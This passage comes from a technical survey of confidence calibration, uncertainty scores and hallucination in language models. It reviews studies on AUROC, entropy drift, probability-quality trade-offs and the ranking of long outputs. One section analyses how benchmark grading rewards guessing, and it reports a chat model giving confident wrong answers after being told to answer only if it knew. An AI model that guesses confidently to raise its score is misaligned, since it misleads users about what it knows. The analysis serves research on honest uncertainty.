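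| Qwen3 4B | 79.6% | 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.0% | 0.804 |
| GLM-4 9B | 83.3% | 0.827 |
| Qwen3 30B | 87.4% | 0.857 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 0.879 |

Apart from SOLAR, models with higher accuracy also have higher AUROC, whatever their size. This supports the first half of the prediction, though the two studies computed confidence slightly differently, which can affect AUROC a great deal. Xie and colleagues found that dividing the raw probability by the total for the options raised Gemma 3 4B's AUROC on yes-or-no reading questions from 0.457, worse than guessing, to 0.788. For GLM-4, the division made almost no difference on any task.

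The second half of the prediction holds less well. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger model had a lower average ECE as well as higher accuracy. Some of the drop in ECE follows directly from the higher accuracy. When a model is nearly certain of almost every answer, its ECE is about equal to its error rate, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Gemma 3 4B was such a model on common-sense questions, since it got 30.3% of them wrong and had an ECE of 0.295.

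A chat model can be well calibrated. On the same common-sense questions, GLM-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 and Gemma 3 12B had one of 0.200, although their accuracies (81.8% and 78.7%) and AUROCs (0.833 and 0.820) were close. Calibration thus seems to depend more on how developers trained a model than on how capable it is.

Training can also change discrimination while accuracy stays about the same. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B further on the seven tasks in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average AUROC of 0.879, reinforcement learning 0.809 and DPO 0.785, although accuracy was between 80.6% and 82.0% for all three. In the small comparison by Matta and colleagues, RLHF lowered the AUROC of sampling agreement to the level of guessing. A more capable model may therefore not have more informative confidence if its developers also change the training.

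The same experiment shows that poor calibration can make it hard to control how often a system looks up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that answers trivia questions from memory and looks up documents only when its confidence is below a threshold. With the original Qwen3 4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the share ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could adjust the number of lookups by changing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and gained 18.75 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 19.75 when it always looked them up.

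### Models built to return probabilities

Some companies now sell decision models, which choose among listed options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them in October 2026 on the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of American medical exams. Accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 89.1% and AUROC from 0.766 to 0.901. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was the most accurate, but Decider V1.1 27B had the highest AUROC.

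A single confidence threshold had very different consequences for different models. These are the answers to which four of the models gave a probability of at least 0.90:

| Model | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 979 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 | 110 | 10.8% |

For a calibrated model, 0.90 is the right threshold when a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. JEV would gain 862 points for its right answers and lose 135 for its mistakes, a total of 727. Solar Decide would gain 907 and lose 990, a total of −83, which is worse than never answering. The average confidence of the accepted answers was almost the same for both models, 0.982 for JEV and 0.979 for Solar Decide. Kev 4B was the least accurate model overall, but it rarely reached 0.90 confidence and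 was usually right when it did.

Confidence can also vary between runs of the same question. Freyer and colleagues ran every question three times, and JEV returned exactly the same probability for its answer on only 45% of them. The changes averaged less than 0.015, so they matter mainly near a threshold, where an application might accept an answer on one run and send it for review on the next.

Calibration errors are much larger on some other material. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that a model called Laya had an average confidence of 0.716 but an accuracy of 9.6%. A model can therefore return a probability for every option without those probabilities being accurate.

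These results provide little evidence about the strongest chat models. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best chat model in Freyer and colleagues' comparison, answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, but the researchers measured confidence only for the decision models. Plaut and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because the company did not provide their token probabilities.

### Single letters, listed options and familiar questions

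A one-letter reply avoids the problem of wording, since one token contains the whole answer. Plaut and colleagues also tried multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, and the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was still 0.83. But their replies were very short, so this does not show that the method works for a paragraph. Token probabilities may also fail to predict correctness when a model reasons at length before it answers, because its conclusion is usually already in the text when it writes the letter. The letter's probability may then reflect only how clearly the reasoning stated that conclusion.

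When a model answers without a fixed list of options, the best method for estimating its confidence depends on the questions. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.895 on the science questions of SciQ but 0.632 on the obscure facts of SimpleQA. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625 on SciQ and 0.754 on SimpleQA. Even with the same method, a model may detect its own mistakes well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

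Listing the options also gives the model information that a user's question usually lacks. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found that some models benefit disproportionately from prompts that include distractors (plausible wrong answers) but remain significantly miscalibrated. Plaut and colleagues note that a low top probability can mean either that several answers are good or that none is. The first case arises in ordinary use, though not in a multiple-choice test with one right answer, and a system that abstains at low confidence would then withhold good answers.

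Models may also have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training, which can inflate the AUROC as well as the accuracy. Suppose a model has memorized half of the questions and answers all of them correctly with a confidence of 0.99. On the other half, it is right 50% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8. The AUROC on the whole test is 0.83, because two thirds of the right answers are memorized ones that rank above every mistake. On new questions, the AUROC is 0.5, so the confidence is useless for finding errors. Freyer and colleagues name exposure to MedQA as a limitation of their study and call for tests on unseen questions. Such tests would also show how much of the link between accuracy and AUROC comes from memorization, since the more accurate models may have memorized more.

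## Whether more probable text is better text

A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, while a story or a summary can be better or worse in many ways, but a language model assigns a probability to either. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) describes how the quality of text rises with its probability only up to a point, after which more probable text is worse. One might instead expect the most probable texts to be the most humanlike, and therefore the best, because developers train base models to predict human writing.

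In machine translation, a model's most probable output is often the empty string. In story writing, searching for highly probable text produces dull, generic prose. Random samples from the same model are usually much less probable, but they can read much better.

### Why the most probable text is untypical

If a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 13%. About three quarters of the time, the number of tails will be between 7 and 13, so a run of 100 heads would look suspicious even though it is the most probable sequence.

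Human writing also regularly contains surprises, such as an unexpected word or a turn in the plot. A program that always picks the most probable token leaves these out.

In information theory, the information in an outcome measures how surprising it is and equals minus the logarithm of its probability. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, each head carries 0.11 nats and each tail 2.30, so 100 heads carry 10.5 nats and 100 flips with ten tails carry 32.5. The average over random sequences of 100 flips, called the entropy, is also 32.5 nats. Meister and colleagues propose the expected information hypothesis, which holds that text seems humanlike when its information is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much less information seems boring, and text with much more is hard to follow. The coin is only an analogy, because the theorem about typical sequences requires conditions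 that most neural language models do not meet.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, a model built for such tasks. They used several methods, some that search for probable text and others that sample at random. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method and task. The researchers estimated the entropy for each story prompt or article from 100 random samples.

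The information content of the human-written stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to have much less information. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the others. The pattern also appeared in information per token, so it was not just an effect of length.

Meister and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It is strongest for text that is too probable, because most of the badly rated stories were of that kind. The right amount of information is also not enough to make a text good, since most random samples from a model, including many poor ones, have information content near the model's entropy.

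### Entropy calibration

The hypothesis assumes that the model's entropy is close to that of human language. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, tested this by comparing two averages of the same quantity:

entropy = average of −ln p(text) over texts that the model writes

log loss = average of −ln p(text) over texts that people write

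A model is entropy calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. The entropy is the loss the model would have if human text followed its probabilities exactly, so a gap means that the model is too uncertain or too certain on average. Text becomes incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. Entropy calibration is a property of whole texts. It differs from the calibration that base models tend to have, which applies to answers grouped by meaning.

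Entropy calibration does not guarantee quality. Like Model A in the first section, a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability is calibrated but useless. It writes gibberish, even though its entropy equals its log loss.

Braverman and colleagues expressed the averages for human text and for model-generated text as an effective number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, the number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 in its own long texts. For three other models, it was 23% to 66% higher in their own texts than on human text. Entropy was about right at the first generated word and then climbed gradually.

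The rise occurs because the model is trained to predict each token after a passage of human text, but when it generates text, it has partly written the preceding passage itself. If it draws an odd word, the context for its next prediction is unlike anything in its training data, so that prediction is less certain and another odd word becomes more likely.

Even a rare error matters in a long text. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the text, and that entropy is 2 nats per token before that and 6 afterward. The chance of derailment is 10% after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000, so the average entropy across texts rises to 2.4 and then 4.5 nats per token. More generally, Braverman and colleagues proved that, for a model with a given small error per token, the largest possible gap between entropy and log loss grows with the square root of the text's length.

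### Larger models accumulate errors too

One might expect larger models to fix the problem, since they predict text better. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, explain why the improvement may be slow. In their simplified model, a text derails when it includes a token that appeared only once in the training data. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of drawing a token seen only once is then proportional to

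m^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and a thousand times more data makes derailing ten times less likely. If α is close to 1, as is typical of human text, the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. A larger dataset contains more rare words, so there are always new ones that the model has seen only once.

Cao and colleagues then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in four families of base models: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. They received 128 tokens of human text, plus the prompt or problem where there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 more. The table compares the predicted exponents with the measured ones, which describe how the gap changes with model size:

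| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (articles) | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests (programs) | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The exponent averaged about −0.05 across the families for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. A model 70 times larger would therefore have a gap about 19% smaller on text and 72% smaller on code. In all families, the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one token to the next, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising.

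The measured exponents are fairly close to the predicted ones, but three datasets are too few to confirm that word frequencies are the cause. The newer families improved faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because the newer families' developers used cleaner and less varied text late in training, but they could not check because only Pythia's developers published their training details.

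### What it costs to lower the entropy

Chat programs usually avoid this drift by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, or by excluding them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

All these methods lower the entropy, but they also make the model a worse description of human text. If a model of the biased coin gives heads its true probability of 0.9, its entropy and log loss are both 0.325 nats per flip. At a temperature of 0.8, it gives heads 0.94, so its entropy falls to 0.228 while its log loss on real flips rises to 0.337. Top-k sampling with k = 1 would never produce tails, so its log loss would be infinite as soon as the coin landed tails.

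Cao and colleagues use log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, because a model has a low loss only if it gives some probability to everything that people write. When they lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell and log loss rose at each step. Entropy and log loss became equal at a similar temperature for small and large models, which may explain why people use about the same settings for both sizes.

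Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow users' requests, also lowered entropy and raised log loss. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. The drop in entropy agrees with the evidence that post-training concentrates probability, and it helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent texts although their base models drift. Part of the rise in log loss may reflect a change of style, since developers do not tune chat models to continue Wikipedia articles.

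Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every complete text to a suitable power, then rescaling so that the total is 1, removes the excess entropy without increasing the log loss. An ordinary temperature instead rescales the probabilities separately at each token. In practice, though, nobody can compute the total over all possible texts.

Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a prediction of how uncertain the rest of the text will be. Their method gives each possible next token a probability proportional to

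p(token)^(1 + a) × exp(−a × H)

where H is the expected entropy of everything that would follow the token, and a is a number fitted at each position. Suppose that two tokens are equally unlikely, but one is an unusual name that fits the story and the other is a slip that would add 10 nats to the entropy of what follows. An ordinary temperature treats them alike. With a = 0.1, the new method makes the slip only 0.37 times as probable as the name.

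The researchers prove that this calibrates the entropy without raising the log loss if another model can predict H accurately. The full procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, but it shows that text can be stable without being less diverse.

### Probability and reward after preference training

For chat models, researchers often measure quality by the score of a reward model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derive a link between this score and probability from the formula for the optimum of RLHF, which the section on post-training gave. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

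ln p₊(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

where p₊ is the probability of text y under the model after preference training, p is its probability under the model before that training (here called the base model), r is the reward, and ln Z is a constant.

Now draw a large sample of texts from the trained model. By the law of large numbers, the average of ln p₊ will be close to minus the model's entropy, which is also a constant. Therefore

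average of ln p(y) + average of r(y)/β ≈ constant

A sample with a higher average base-model log-probability must have a lower average reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and the constant is −30. A sample with an average log-probability of −60 then has an average reward of 3, and one with −65 has an average reward of 3.5.

The probability in this trade-off is the base model's, so the result does not imply that the texts that are most probable under a chat model are worse. By the same formula, if two texts are equally probable under the base model, the one with the higher reward is more probable under the trained model.

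The trade-off also applies only to averages over large samples, which the paper calls corpora. Individual texts can follow the opposite pattern, as in this example with two texts in each sample:

| Sample | First text | Second text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: log-probability | −80 | −40 | −60 |
| A: reward | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B: log-probability | −85 | −45 | −65 |
| B: reward | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

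Within each sample, the more probable text has the higher reward, and the correlation over all four texts is 0.97. But the sample with the higher average probability has the lower average reward. This kind of reversal between individuals and groups is called Simpson's paradox.

Tan and colleagues found the same reversal in a version of Llama 2 7B trained with RLHF. Large samples drawn in the same way have nearly the same averages, so the researchers used 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature and generated 2,000 answers with each. The rank correlation between base-model probability and reward was 0.38 across individual answers, but the correlation between average probability and average reward was −0.93 across samples. Higher temperatures gave answers that were less probable under the base model and had higher rewards on average.

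The −0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than its 50,000 samples suggest. The researchers made those samples by redrawing from the same 25 sets of answers, so most of the correlation reflects differences among 25 settings of one model. The positive correlation mixes answers to 1,000 prompts, so it does not show whether the more probable of two answers to the same prompt is better. The reward model also scored only helpfulness, which is one kind of quality.

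### Why a calibrated generator produces false statements

Text can be fluent and typical but still false. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model matching its training distribution well will produce some plausible falsehoods (hallucinations), even if its training data contains no errors.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". But if a model writes whole sentences of this kind by sampling likely words, nearly all of the sentences will be false.

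The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements, of which 200 appear only once. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that it does not appear among the other 999 is 200/1,000, or 20%. This is also a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new to the training set.

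The training statements account for only about 80% of what the source produces, so a model that only repeated them would be miscalibrated, because it would give them a total probability of 100%. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% to statements it has not seen. Which of these are true cannot be told from the training data, and far more of them are false, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

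The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when n is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The simplest version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The theorem uses an unusual definition of calibration, which compares how often the model produces certain statements with how often they occur in the source, whereas confidence calibration compares confidence with accuracy. A model could produce a false birthday, attach a confidence of 1/365 to it and still have perfectly calibrated confidence. The theorem therefore does not prevent a chat model from having accurate confidence.

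The bound also depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of the model's statements about lunches will be false. Books and articles usually appear in many lists and catalogs, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although real models have often done so. The theorem does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Invented references and wrong sums must have other causes, such as limited capacity.

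Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not make false statements inevitable. Post-training can reduce them while worsening calibration. They illustrate this with OpenAI's two GPT-4 diagrams, but those measure calibration on multiple-choice letters, not calibration as the theorem defines it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the theorem to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. The paper proves that

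rate of errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid responses / erroneous responses) − miscalibration

The classifier's error rate is measured on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. If no classifier could tell true birthdays from false ones, a calibrated model would also produce false birthdays. When 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

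The inequality also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, perhaps because it receives words as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Whether giving up calibration helps

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they controlled. They first trained simple models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, on lists of facts about movies. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false-statement rate could stay below the share of facts that appeared only once because miscalibration also rose.

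They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples to make the models miscalibrated. In one experiment with T5-Small, 28% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the rate of false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

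The best timing depended on the model. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased false statements in the two GPT-2 models, which improved by 8% to 10% with early repetition. Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it produces them more often and uncertain statements less often. They warn that the model may then bring up these facts too often.

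Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that miscalibration helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements. Suppose there are at most K facts and U possible statements outside the training data, each equally likely to be true. The chance that any one of them is true is then at most K/U. If the model gives new statements a total probability of g, its expected rate of false statements is at least

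g × (1 − K/U)

With 1,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, 99.9999% of the new statements a model writes would be false on average, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data does not help if the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid falsehoods entirely only by never writing anything that was not in its training data.

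This conclusion shows how strong the assumptions are. People and language models often infer new truths from known ones, but the theory excludes such facts by treating all unseen statements alike. Das and Srivastava also point out that the theory counts a statement as true only if it appears in the source. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. They suggest that feedback on a model's statements could reduce falsehoods without stopping the model from producing new statements.

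### Grading that rewards guessing

A system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never make a false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this example to argue that only calibrated base models have to err. Chat models could abstain, so the researchers look for another reason why they still guess. In one test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

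Their explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30. Another gives the same 70 answers and guesses on the rest, getting 3 right and 27 wrong. The second model scores 73 to the first model's 70, and developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will favor it.

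The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

The proposed remedy is to change how these benchmarks are scored instead of adding separate tests for hallucination, which the main scores would outweigh. Each question would include a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. By the rule for abstaining in the previous section, answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the model that abstains scores 70 and the other scores 46. The target has to be stated because the right point at which to abstain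 depends on the penalty. Testers could also check whether a model abstains at the right point for each target, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

The mathematics of this argument is simple and correct, but the paper does not measure how much benchmark scores influence post-training or test whether new scoring rules would reduce false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models. As the section on post-training described, these also give higher scores to confident answers, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that bias.

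A stronger claim is that hallucination can never be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with every computable true answer on all inputs. This is compatible with the database example because the two results define hallucination differently. The proof's definition includes any mismatch with the true answer, presumably even "I don't know", while the system with the database avoids falsehoods by leaving most questions unanswered.

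Abstaining well also requires a model to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The AUROC figures for short answers show that many chat models can do this to some extent. Whether to abstain is less clear for longer text, because one answer may contain many statements, some true and some false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts a response with any falsehood as an error, but acknowledges that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains.

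## Whether uncertainty ranks longer outputs by quality

A summary can omit one important point and get the rest right, and a translation can be accurate but clumsy. An uncertainty score is useful for such text if it rises as quality falls, because a user can then check or discard the worst outputs first.

### Measures for graded quality

The ECE compares confidence with the share of correct answers, so it needs outputs that are right or wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. Longer text is usually graded on a scale instead, such as a judge's rating or the overlap with a reference text. Many uncertainty scores also have no upper limit and can't be read as probabilities; for example, a semantic entropy of 3 nats does not correspond to any particular chance of error.

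Many researchers call an output correct if its grade is above some threshold, and then compute the AUROC of an uncertainty score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that the choice of threshold can change which score has the highest AUROC. They graded GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA questions with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer's probability looked worse than the other uncertainty scores when the threshold was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8.

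Other measures use the grades directly. Suppose a model writes four outputs:

| Output | Quality | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same n items. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here we rank the outputs from best to worst and from least to most uncertain. The two rankings differ only for B and C, by one rank each, so Σ d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Papers that correlate quality with uncertainty would report −0.8. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) uses this correlation as its test of calibration, although the correlation measures only discrimination.

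A rank correlation does not tell a user how much quality improves by acting on the score. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) does. It discards the most uncertain outputs one at a time and tracks the average quality of those that remain:

| Outputs kept | Discarding by uncertainty | Discarding by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

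Discarding at random would leave the expected average at 0.55 throughout. The gains over 0.55 add up to 0.65 with the uncertainty score and 0.75 with a perfect ranking, so the PRR is 0.65 / 0.75 = 0.87. In general,

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for a perfect ranking − area for random)

where each area lies under a curve of average quality against the share discarded. A useless score has a PRR of 0, and one that discards good outputs first has a negative PRR. The result also depends on how far the discarding goes. If we stop after half of the outputs, the PRR in the example is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

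Huang and colleagues propose a third measure, rank-calibration. Let q(u) be the average quality of outputs with uncertainty u. A score U is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

P(U ≤ u) = P(q(U) ≥ q(u))

Outputs in the least uncertain 10% should then also be in the top 10% by expected quality. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average difference between these two percentile ranks. To estimate it, the researchers sort the outputs into equal-sized groups by uncertainty and compare each group's rank in uncertainty with its rank in average quality. If A to D were the averages of four such groups, B and C would each be one place off out of a possible three, and the RCE would be (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.17.

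When outputs are either right or wrong, rank-calibration is ordinary calibration with the scale ignored. Huang and colleagues prove that some strictly decreasing function always turns a rank-calibrated uncertainty score into calibrated confidence, and that any strictly decreasing function of calibrated confidence is rank-calibrated. Rank-calibration error (RCE) and expected calibration error (ECE) are nonetheless unrelated in size, since for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has one as its RCE and the other as its ECE.

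A score can have a low RCE and still be of little use, because RCE ignores how much quality differs between groups. For example, if four groups of outputs, ordered from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the RCE is zero, but discarding the most uncertain group would barely improve average quality. Model A from the first section, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, also has an RCE of zero. The PRR is more informative for choosing which outputs to check.

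### Results by task

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares more than two dozen uncertainty scores on question answering, translation and summarization. The table gives the PRR for the base model Mistral 7B. The benchmark labels these figures "PRR 50%", which apparently means it discards at most half of the outputs. COMET is a neural network that grades translation quality, and AlignScore is one that grades agreement in meaning.

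| Score | MMLU (accuracy) | TriviaQA (AlignScore) | German–English (COMET) | German–English (AlignScore) | News summaries (AlignScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Per-token probability | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Degree matrix | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
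| P(True) | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.19 |

SAR combines probabilities from several samples and gives more weight to the words and samples that matter most for the meaning. The degree matrix score is 1 minus the average similarity between samples. Both take several times as much computation as the first two scores, which need only one output.

On multiple-choice questions, the scores that need little compute were better than those that need more, and on trivia they were nearly as good. They also did well on translation when COMET measured quality. Results were similar for Stable LM 2 12B, the other base model in the comparison. Its whole-output probability was the best score on MMLU and tied with SAR, at 0.50, on German–English translation measured by COMET.

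With AlignScore as the measure of quality, the degree matrix performed best on the same translations. Some of this advantage may come from shared mistakes, because the degree matrix uses a network that predicts whether one text implies another, and AlignScore measures something similar.

Sampling was clearly better only on summarization, and that evidence is weak because the base models wrote poor summaries. Their summaries had average AlignScores of 0.07 for Mistral and 0.03 for Stable LM, compared with more than 0.8 for their translations. The test therefore measures how well a score finds the rare acceptable summary in a mostly bad set. Ranking a chat model's summaries is a different task, since most of them are presumably acceptable.

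The benchmark tested whole-output scores for chat models only on questions with short answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the best score again depended on the task. Stated confidence reached a PRR of 0.44 on MMLU, where no sampling method exceeded 0.32. On TriviaQA, the best sampling method reached 0.60 and the best form of stated confidence reached 0.55.

When the researchers grouped all the base models' outputs by length, the PRR of whole-output probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those longer than 210. The degree matrix's PRR barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. The groups also differ in task. Multiple-choice answers fill the shortest group, while math solutions, translations and summaries fill the longest ones.

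*Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) found the same decline from task to task. When a model always picked the most probable token, whole-output probability had a PRR of 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.46 on translation scored by COMET, and 0.02 on summaries scored by AlignScore. On the programming problems of HumanEval, it was −0.11 (± about 0.09). Another decoding method lowered the PRR on TriviaQA to 0.16 but raised that on translation scored by AlignScore from 0.19 to 0.50.

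*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scores on answers given without reasoning, using four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over seven measures on the small models, the degree matrix and a related score that estimates the number of distinct meanings ranked highest. Whole-output probability came next and was the best of the scores that need only one output.

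These averages combine tasks with very different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the degree matrix had an AUROC of 0.70 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.68 for whole-output probability. On HumanEval, where tests decide whether a program works, it scored only 0.55, compared with 0.64 for per-token probability. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each of its figures is uncertain by about 0.04, and the degree matrix may have done no better than guessing.

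No single score is best by rank-calibration either. For answers from Llama 2 7B Chat graded by ROUGE-L, Huang and colleagues measured a rank-calibration error (RCE, lower is better) for answer probability of 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.053 on SQuAD and 0.211 on Natural Questions. For the degree matrix, the errors were 0.027, 0.179 and 0.035. A score unrelated to quality would put the groups in random order, which gives an RCE of about one third. Eccentricity, the worst score in the comparison, came close to that on SQuAD, with 0.304.

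### How length distorts the comparison

Longer outputs have a lower total probability, so they look more uncertain even when they are no worse. If the measure of quality also penalizes length, the uncertainty score appears to detect errors that do not exist.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and two correct replies are "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L usually combines the share of the reference that the reply contains (1 for both replies) with the share of the reply that matches the reference (1 for the shorter reply and 1/6 for the longer one), which gives scores of 1 and 0.29. At the common threshold of 0.5, the longer reply counts as wrong. It also has a lower total probability, so the uncertainty score is counted as detecting a mistake.

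Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty scores on the same question-answering outputs, using seven measures of correctness. The ranking of the scores changed with the measure. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, did well when word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings determined correctness, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

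To find out which measures to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. Language model judges matched the human labels most closely. The researchers suggest that length bias explains why whole-output probability ranked so high in a 2023 LM-Polygraph study.

Random errors in the labels are less harmful. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a judge flips each label with probability p, the AUROC becomes

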